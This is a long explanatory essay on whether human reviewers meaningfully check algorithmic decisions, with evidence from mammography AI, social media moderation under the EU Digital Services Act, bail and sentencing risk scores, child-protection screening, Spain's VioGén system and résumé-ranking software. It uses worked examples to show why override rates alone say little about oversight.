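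Radiologists seem to neglect software's advice in real screening too. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, software read the mammograms of about 55,000 women as a third reader alongside two radiologists, and radiologists then decided whom to recall in a consensus discussion. DOTmed reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women whom the software alone had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom a single radiologist had flagged.

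This would make sense if the software's flags were less reliable. But Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the software had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The radiologists therefore seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the software's flags. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it averages over all recalled women, while a difference in standards would show in the borderline cases.

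### How deference and neglect fit together

A radiologist can rely on software too little overall and still accept most of its mistakes. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the radiologist accepts its answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. They will reject 19 correct answers and accept four of the five wrong ones. The radiologist is underusing the software, yet catches only 20% of its mistakes, which looks like deference. Telling the radiologist to trust the software more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The radiologist needs to get better at distinguishing the software's correct answers from its wrong ones, which is the third condition.

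For the same reason, good overall results can hide how rarely readers catch the software's errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, software raised the readers' area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, from 68.9% to 90.0%. But the readers went along with the software 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm.

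Agarwal and colleagues explain their own results more precisely. They found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, but also treated it as independent of their own reading. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so the radiologists counted some of the evidence twice.

A made-up example shows how these two mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9, and what the radiologist sees on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. Suppose also that the AI has already taken into account everything the radiologist sees. The right answer is then the AI's answer. But the radiologist doesn't fully trust the AI, so they reduce its multiplier to its square root, then multiply the odds by both that and their own 4.

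| | AI unsure (multiplies the odds by 4) | AI confident (multiplies the odds by 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 31% | 31% |
| Right answer | 31% | 92% |
| Radiologist with the AI | 47% | 82% |

In the experiment, when the AI is unsure, its estimate adds no new information, and double counting moves the radiologist away from the right answer. The radiologist gets much closer to the right answer when the AI is confident, but still falls short of it.

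Agreement between a radiologist and software is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. An X-ray meets the second condition, which requires evidence that doesn't come from the filter, but two readings of the same image are likely to share some mistakes. A patient's history is a more useful check because the AI hasn't used it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They keep this conclusion in the latest version of their paper, revised in November 2025. This division might well improve accuracy, but no one would review the cases given to the AI.

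### Reader bias across a whole programme

Whether deference harms patients depends on who defers and what other checks the programme has. In 2024, researchers in Victoria, Australia, simulated five ways of using AI in breast screening, based on 149,105 past exams. In the current system, two radiologists read each exam independently, and a third decides if they disagree. The table shows the results before accounting for any influence of the AI on the radiologists.

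| Who reads the exams | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements (current system) | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| One radiologist (average) | 66.3% | 95.6% |
| AI in place of one of the first two radiologists | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| AI decides the clearest cases, radiologists the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| AI sends low-risk exams to one radiologist, the rest to the current system | 77.2% | 95.7% |

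The researchers then assumed that radiologists would switch to the AI's answer in up to half of the cases where they disagreed with it. For a radiologist working alone, switching indiscriminately improves the result, because the AI is better than the average radiologist. Automation bias therefore moves the result towards the AI's 75%.

Deferring to the AI does more harm where the AI replaces one of the first two radiologists. In that setup, the AI can influence only the third reader, who finds 97.5% of the cancers among disputed exams but also raises many false alarms. The AI is less sensitive, so a third reader who defers to it finds fewer of those cancers. Even so, the third reader could switch to the AI's decision in roughly 30% of disagreements before the programme's sensitivity fell below its current level.

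The triage arrangement in the last row, which resembles the one in MASAI, depends most on how well radiologists judge the AI's advice. If they switched to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements, but only when the AI was right, sensitivity would reach about 83%. If they switched only when it was wrong, sensitivity would fall to about 73%. Switching regardless of who was right would make little difference. Real radiologists will do some of each, and the simulation doesn't estimate how much of each. It also leaves out the effects of changing prevalence.

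Results from clinics that have adopted such tools vary, as would be expected if the benefit depends on the reader. AuntMinnie reports that Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 exams from before a US practice introduced an AI tool with 24,520 from after, and found no significant change in cancer detection or recall. One radiologist reads each exam at that practice. In another US study, described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 exams with an AI-driven workflow, up from 3.76, which was about the same rate as breast specialists using the workflow.

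The second result is good for patients, but it is not evidence that the general radiologists were checking the software well, because radiologists who accepted every suggestion from a tool better than themselves would also find more cancers. To learn whether radiologists provide oversight, a clinic would have to look separately at the cases the tool gets wrong. Ordinary screening produces too few of these cases for most clinics to measure oversight without a deliberate test.

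## Content moderators and flagged posts

The radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM saw every scan, whatever score the software gave it. Moderators at large social media companies see only a small share of posts, and software chooses most of those. In the first half of 2026 TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, and Drecksler (2026) reports that 94.1% of those removals had no human review.

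### Which posts a moderator sees

A typical moderation pipeline starts with a classifier, software that gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break a rule. The company sets two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold and leaves up posts that score below the lower one. Only the uncertain cases in between go into a queue for human moderators, so the moderators don't see the posts that the software removed or left up automatically.

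Suppose a million posts include 20,000 violations, and the classifier scores them like this:

| Score | Posts | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| Below 0.60 | 970,000 | 2,300 |

If the company automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or higher and sends those scoring from 0.60 up to 0.95 to moderators, the moderators read 20,000 posts, or 2% of the total. No one checks the 300 harmless posts that the software removes or the 2,300 violations that it leaves up.

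Suppose the company wants a shorter queue. It could lower the upper threshold to 0.80, which would cut 5,000 reviews and wrongly remove another 1,500 posts, assuming moderators would have judged them correctly. Or it could raise the lower threshold to 0.80, which would cut 15,000 reviews and leave up another 4,500 violations. Both changes add three errors for every ten posts that moderators no longer read. But people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain, while a violation that stays up may not bother anyone enough to report it.

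A threshold that works well on one kind of post can fail on another. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and applied it to Reddit comments. Only 58% of the Reddit comments that scored above 0.93 were toxic. If a company automatically removed posts above that score, about two in five removals would be wrong, and no moderator would see the mistakes.

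### What the EU figures show

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders two sources of data on moderation. Platforms must send a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they restrict a post or account, and the largest platforms must also publish summary reports twice a year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from eight platforms.

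Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms label automation in very different ways. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs that way, although their summary reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X acted on almost every post the day it appeared. Platforms and regulators discussed such inconsistencies in December at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

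TikTok's figure is the most informative of these, but it shows only how often software acted alone. For the other 9%, a person may have read the post carefully or simply approved the software's proposal. The database also has no entries for posts that a platform took no action on, so it can't show what the filter missed.

The summary reports include error rates for the automated systems. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

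| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because it also counts every harmless post that the software correctly leaves alone. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads, so the very low recall for user content may come from an unusual way of counting.

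TikTok's recall figure is also somewhat suspect. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same period, the same figure TikTok gave for recall. The match suggests that TikTok divided the violations its software caught by all the violations it knew about. If so, the figure leaves out violations that neither the software nor a moderator found, which is the selective labels problem again.

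The precision figure is more useful. If 2.4% of TikTok's automated removals were still wrong in the first half of 2026, the company wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in that period without a person looking at them first. It is harder to say whether the software is improving. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% for the second half. But the EU introduced its standard reporting template between the two, and TikTok also began to count comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

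All these error rates describe the filter. Judging the human review would require knowing how often moderators overrule the software and how often they are right to do so. Maynard, who built a dashboard of the reports, lists the contents of the standard tables, which include the number of moderators and the languages they work in but not their error rates.

### Fewer moderators

TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content at the end of June 2024, when it had 150.5 million users there, according to Social Media Today. By the first half of 2026, Drecksler reports, it had 3,738 moderators and 189 million users. The number of users per moderator therefore rose from about 24,000 to about 51,000. TikTok had added 64 moderators over the previous half-year, pausing the decline. But *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company was cutting moderators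 again in November and that dismissed workers were fighting the decision.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on advanced AI systems (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline refers to staff, but *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a target of more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. AI could take over 90% of the reviews without replacing 90% of the staff, because the remaining cases are probably harder and take longer to review.

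*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the platforms were moving part of the work to people elsewhere as well as turning to AI.

Whether moderation has got worse is disputed. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess" and the software struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

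Both accounts could be true. Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while decisions in a less common language get worse. Meta also compared software with humans, which doesn't show how well humans catch the software's mistakes. As in Córdoba, results may improve overall while fewer people can notice the errors that remain.

Meta says people will still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. If other platforms do the same, much of the remaining human review will happen after the software has acted, and often only if somebody complains.

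### Letting people choose when to trust the software

A person could choose in advance which kinds of decisions to leave to the software, instead of approving each one. Lai and colleagues tested this approach, which they call conditional delegation, with 240 crowdworkers.

Participants searched a set of comments, looked at the classifier's labels, and chose keywords for which they trusted those labels. The system then flagged a comment only if it contained one of those keywords and the classifier also rated it toxic. A comparison group saw no labels and wrote ordinary keyword rules, of the kind volunteer Reddit moderators already use, which flagged every comment containing a chosen keyword. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, on which the classifier performed well, and half with Reddit comments, on which it performed much worse.

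The participants' choices made the classifier's flags more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia, conditional delegation also beat ordinary keyword rules. One of the best keywords on that site was "you", because the classifier was good at telling a personal attack from a normal use of the word. On Reddit, however, conditional delegation did no better than ordinary rules, because participants could not avoid enough of the weak classifier's mistakes to make the classifier worth using.

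Some participants also saw a list of the words that the classifier relied on most. They produced rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than the comparison group's. Many had picked words from the list, including a common swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. Participants seem to have treated the list as suggestions for rules, but they needed a reason to check the classifier.

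Conditional delegation helps oversight because people can read the comments and form their own view before the software acts, and they don't have to keep up with a queue. But it doesn't solve the coverage problem. In this experiment, comments that matched no rule received no action, and Lai and colleagues measured precision and the number of comments caught, not the share of toxic comments missed.

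The results may also not carry over to professional moderators, because almost two thirds of the participants said they knew little or nothing about content moderation. Lai and colleagues tried a version of their classifier in a real Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. Those moderators weren't deferring to the software, but they could get rid of it, which a contractor working for Meta can't do.

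Neither this experiment nor the platforms' reports show how often working moderators stop a wrong flag, or whether seeing the software's label makes them less likely to do so. The radiology results give some reason to expect moderators to defer to the software. But moderators apply rules that leave more room for interpretation, and they may see far more false alarms, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

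### User reports and appeals

In principle, reports and appeals cover the posts that the ordinary queue leaves out, because they can bring a post to a moderator whatever score the software gave it. A report can expose a violation in a post that scored below the lower threshold, and an appeal can reverse the wrongful removal of one that scored above the upper threshold.

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone report content they believe is illegal. Software may make the first decision on a report, as long as the platform discloses this. The person who reported the post or the person who posted it can then complain to the platform about the decision. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from deciding them by automated means alone. It doesn't specify how much a supervisor has to do on each complaint,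 so a platform could still try to meet the requirement with a nominal sign-off.

According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Act began to apply, or about 50 million. Appeals therefore correct many decisions. But 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The figure also doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed each complaint, or whether they should have reversed more.

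Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. Across more than 1,800 cases, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The rate is probably higher than for internal appeals partly because only determined users get this far.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Appeals should be much better at revealing wrongful removals than violations left up. Someone whose post is removed usually knows and cares. A violation left up leads to an appeal only if somebody sees the post, reports it, learns that the platform has refused to act, and decides to appeal.

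The public database suggests that little enforcement starts with a formal report. Of the 169 million TikTok statements that Trujillo and colleagues examined, 59,412, or about one in 2,850, came from Article 16 notices. Those notices cover only allegedly illegal content, so the count leaves out many ordinary user reports.

People sometimes challenge decisions to leave a post up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, accepts these disputes as well as those over removals and suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 70% of platforms' decisions to leave reported hate speech up, from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. These are disputed cases and not a random sample, but they show that a lack of appeals would be poor evidence that few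 violations stay up. Civil society groups submitted some of the disputes, and most posts have no organised group watching them.

Demotion, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without removing it, should also produce few appeals. A user may see only that the post has attracted little attention, as most posts do. But in the EU, the Act requires platforms to explain demotions and gives users a right to challenge them. The Commission's total doesn't separate appeals against demotions from other appeals, so it can't show how often people use that right.

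Even a successful appeal may change nothing, because the independent bodies cannot bind platforms. The Register reports that Appeals Centre Europe knew of only "a handful" of cases from civil society groups in which platforms had acted on its rulings. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the Act.

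The imbalance in appeals can mislead a company about where to set its thresholds. In the earlier example, suppose that one in ten people appeal when the software wrongly removes their post, and that one in 200 violations left up leads to a complaint. Lowering the upper threshold would bring 150 more complaints, and raising the lower one would bring about 23. A company that relied on complaints would think the second change much safer, even though it would cause three times as many errors. To find the violations nobody reported, the company would have to check a random sample of the posts it left up.

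## Judges, caseworkers and risk scores

Platforms don't publish how often moderators overrule their software, but researchers have counted how often judges overrule algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic US city went against the algorithm in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention. These overrides look like the opposite of automation bias, but they amount to oversight only if the judges reject the wrong recommendations and keep the right ones.

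### How a score reaches the person who decides

A risk score uses recorded facts about someone, such as their age and past convictions, to estimate how likely they are to do a particular thing, such as miss a court date. Officials use these scores for several kinds of decision.

| Setting | What the score predicts | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin | Missing court, a new crime, a new violent crime | Release without a deposit, or cash bail |
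| Sentencing in Virginia | Reoffending | Whether to send someone to prison, and for how long |
| Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | A child's later removal from home | Whether to investigate a call to the hotline |
| Domestic-violence policing in Spain | Further violence by a partner or former partner | How much police protection to give |

Most of the scores used in criminal courts are simple. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, each risk factor is worth points, and the points for new crime add up to a total between 0 and 30. The software groups the totals into six levels. It recommends detention at level six, which covers about 16% of defendants, and release, with or without regular check-ins, for everyone else.

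Where to set the cut-off is a policy choice about how many people to jail unnecessarily to prevent one offence. A judge can therefore reject a recommendation because they think the defendant is safer or more dangerous than the score indicates, or because they accept the score but think the cut-off is too strict or too lenient.

These tools make plenty of mistakes for a reviewer to catch. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites a survey of six American bail tools whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given a randomly chosen defendant who got into trouble and one who didn't, the tools would score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

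Real oversight here depends mainly on whether judges and call screeners have independent evidence and can use it to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Coverage is less of a problem, because a judge decides every defendant's bail, whatever the score, and a call screener hears every call.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from it. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, from 63% to 100%. It rose by four points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail. The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment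 in Action* (2018) that even the initial change in bail-setting faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The Kentucky figures show that judges often rejected the default, but not whether they were right to. Someone who thinks the default was too lenient towards moderate-risk defendants would count many of these overrides as improvements. That view isn't unreasonable, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

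Recommendations can still matter considerably in close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, if someone commits a crime after being released, the judge can point to the lenient recommendation. If so, some judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, much like the radiologists who felt legally obliged to follow up findings they doubted.

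Since 2003, Virginia judges have received risk scores when sentencing some people convicted of felonies. The legislature wanted to keep more low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences, but that judges systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

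It is hard to say how many of the Virginia overrides were mistakes. Judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. That is an error if the only goal is to prevent crime, but a judge may also think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The overrides therefore worked against the legislature's goal, but whether they made sentencing worse depends on how one weighs prison against crime.

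### The Dane County trial

Most studies of risk scores compare courts before and after they adopt a score, so other changes can distort the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found modest falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

A randomised trial in Dane County avoided this problem. For every arrest, researchers calculated a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. They showed both to the judge in a random half of the cases. Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the same interim data, covering 1,891 cases.

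Because the recommendation existed even when the judge didn't see it, one can compare how often the judge imposed cash bail after seeing it and without seeing it. The percentages here are calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
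| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendations somewhat changed which defendants got cash bail, but barely changed how many did. It also didn't make the decisions more accurate. The judge was about as likely with the recommendations as without them to impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved, or to release someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge pick the right ones to override.

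The selective labels problem is that nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem because the two groups should contain about the same number of defendants who would behave if released. If the judge releases fewer of these defendants in one group, the judge must be imposing cash bail on more of them in that group.

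The trial also shows why an override rate is hard to interpret. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24% of cases when the judge saw it, and in 30% when the judge didn't. Most of the apparent overrides were probably decisions the judge would have made anyway, though a court that published only the 24% figure might seem to have a judge who considers the software's advice and rejects it one time in four.

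Following every PSA recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on many more people who didn't need it. So the judge's overrides improved on automatic compliance, although the judge could have made equally good decisions without seeing the score. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show the judge the PSA only for defendants with many risk factors, which would have cut the rate of wrong decisions about new crime by one percentage point.

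The trial covers one county and one tool, and the interim data include only around 40% of its cases, so the final results could differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still consider the trial reasonably well powered and take the null result as evidence that such scores are far from transforming criminal justice.

### Most judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues examined whether judges' overrides add anything to the algorithm's predictions, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

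They separated strictness from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The right comparison is with the 80 defendants who have the lowest risk scores. If ten of those would have done either, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking led to two extra cases of misconduct. A judge who followed the ranking but chose a different cut-off would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

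Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The behavior of the defendants those judges release indicates how the whole group would behave.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The estimates also suggest that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

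That last result comes from comparing two rates. About 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released later missed court or were arrested. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the city had released everybody. So the defendants the judges released were, if anything, slightly riskier than the average defendant, and those they detained were safer.

The gap between those two numbers is small, and the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more secure, and it held up when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent ones. (Releasing everybody would lower the *rate* of misconduct among released defendants, but not the amount of it.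 There would be about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would be free.)

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This wasn't only luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. But the better judges were hard to recognise, because they had similar experience and politics to the rest and were no more or less likely to override the algorithm. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a past career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group.

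These results seem to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the recommendations. The main reason may be that the studies measure different things. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge imposed it in about 25%. Much of the judge's advantage could therefore come from being less strict than the PSA's cut-off, a kind of difference that Angelova and colleagues deliberately removed. The judge may or may not have been good at ranking defendants by risk. The studies also involve different tools, and bail hearings in one county can't represent judges in general.

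### Where bad overrides come from

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had little independent evidence. They usually made their decision before the hearing, from a written report that also displayed the score. The hearing typically lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and almost never a prosecutor present. The information available to the judge but not to the algorithm was mostly a few extra items in the report, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address, and any warning from a pretrial services officer.

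The more accurate and less accurate judges saw the same information but used it differently. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict more. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the more accurate judges did. The more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

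Unrelated cases also influenced the less accurate judges. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges became much more likely to override the algorithm and detain low-risk defendants. The additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

In Virginia, race helped predict when judges would depart from the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these departures meant longer sentences for Black defendants and suggest that the judges' own bias may be responsible. But the power to override doesn't always increase disparities. Angelova and colleagues found that roughly a third of the judges they studied had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have produced, and that more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

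So independent evidence, the second condition, does not guarantee the third, the ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The extra information helped a few judges improve on the algorithm but led most of them to make new mistakes.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has helped by scoring each referral from 1 to 20, based on the family's records in county databases.

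For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were sometimes too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared how screeners responded to correct and wrong ones. Screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

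The screeners could do this because they had heard the allegation, which the software did not use, and could look up the family's history themselves. A low score would seem odd to a screener who had just heard an alarming report about a family with several earlier referrals. The mistake was in the calculation, and the screeners still had access to the records that could expose it.

A screener would probably find it harder to notice an error caused by misleading county records. The records might be misleading because poorer families use more public services and so leave more data behind, and checking them would then only confirm the score. The study also compares how often screeners followed correct and incorrect scores, and a lower rate for incorrect ones doesn't mean that screeners caught them all. Still, the screeners were handling real families' cases, and they did distinguish between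 good and bad output, which few of the radiologists in the experiments did reliably.

### Police who rarely change the score

In Spain's VioGén system, which began in 2007, a police officer fills in a questionnaire after a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level if it seems too low. In a 2022 audit, Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases.

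An officer has usually spoken to the woman, so they may know things that the questionnaire leaves out. But the software also works from the officer's answers. If the woman is too frightened to mention a threat, or the officer misunderstands her, the omission or mistake affects both the score and the officer's own impression of the danger. A VioGén officer has less to compare the score with than the Allegheny screeners did, who had both the call and the records and could notice when the two didn't match.

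The low rate of changes could also mean that the scores are usually reasonable, that officers are short of time, or that they don't want to be responsible for departing from the official result. The 95% figure is consistent with all of these explanations. A fault like the one in Allegheny would help researchers distinguish between them if they could check whether officers changed the wrong scores more often than the right ones.

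An online experiment suggests that people can fail to correct an algorithm's errors even when they are free to change its predictions. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 participants to choose between an algorithm's predictions and those of an equally accurate person. Some participants had to accept the prediction as it stood, while others could adjust it. The option to adjust made participants seven percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. But it also made the final predictions less accurate, because participants changed good recommendations and were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was at its worst.

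The participants were not trained officials and nobody's safety was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to police work. The result is still worrying, because an agency that adds a human sign-off to make its software more acceptable could gain that acceptance while making worse decisions.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a filter makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and three reviewers each sign off on all of them.

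| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations fixed | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Overrides 20 with skill | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The last two reviewers have the same override rate, but one halves the number of errors and the other raises it by more than half. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are correct. Meeting that threshold gets harder as the filter improves.

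The high override rates in court show that judges don't always follow the software, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this should ease fears about automation bias. But judges, like radiologists, can disagree with the software often and still accept most of its mistakes.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If VioGén's risk levels were right 95% of the time and officers changed only the 5% that were wrong, oversight would be excellent and the published figure would be the same. Neither an agency defending its sign-off nor a critic of it can therefore prove their case with the override rate alone. Both would need to know which recommendations staff changed and whether those were the wrong ones.

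US courts have already had to consider what it means when judges often disagree with release recommendations. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial services department's recommendations as much as 66% of the time. The federal judge did not treat the local judges as a working safeguard, and ruled that the county's cash-bail system violated the Constitution because their decisions were arbitrary in practice. An appeals court upheld the ruling.

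## Recruiters and shortlists

Coverage is a much bigger problem in hiring than in the courts, because a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the 20 or 30 that software puts at the top.

### How software makes a shortlist

Hiring software can reject applicants who lack a requirement such as a licence, rank the rest, and recommend whom to interview. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, which offers several such tools. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to contact. Each employer chooses whether to switch them on.

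One way to rank résumés is to have a language model turn the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers, then sort the résumés by how closely their numbers match the job's. The applicant's name and club memberships are part of the text, so they can change the ranking even when the work history stays the same. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ranked résumés this way with three language models and looked at the top 10%. Equal treatment would have made white men 50% of that group, but they made up 61% to 84%, depending on the type of job and on whether the other résumés belonged to Black, Asian or Hispanic men.

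A recruiter who reads every application judges whether each person could do the job, while a recruiter given a shortlist picks the best of 20 people already selected by the software's criteria. If those criteria favour people whose past job titles match the vacancy, the recruiter sees 20 conventional careers and cannot choose someone who changed profession.

A recruiter can also choose fairly from a shortlist and still produce an unfair result. Suppose 400 equally qualified people apply, half from group A and half from group B. The software shortlists 15 from A and 5 from B, and the recruiter picks 8 to interview without regard to group.

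| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Shortlisted | 15 | 5 |
| Interviewed | 6 | 2 |
| Share of shortlist interviewed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of applicants interviewed | 3% | 1% |

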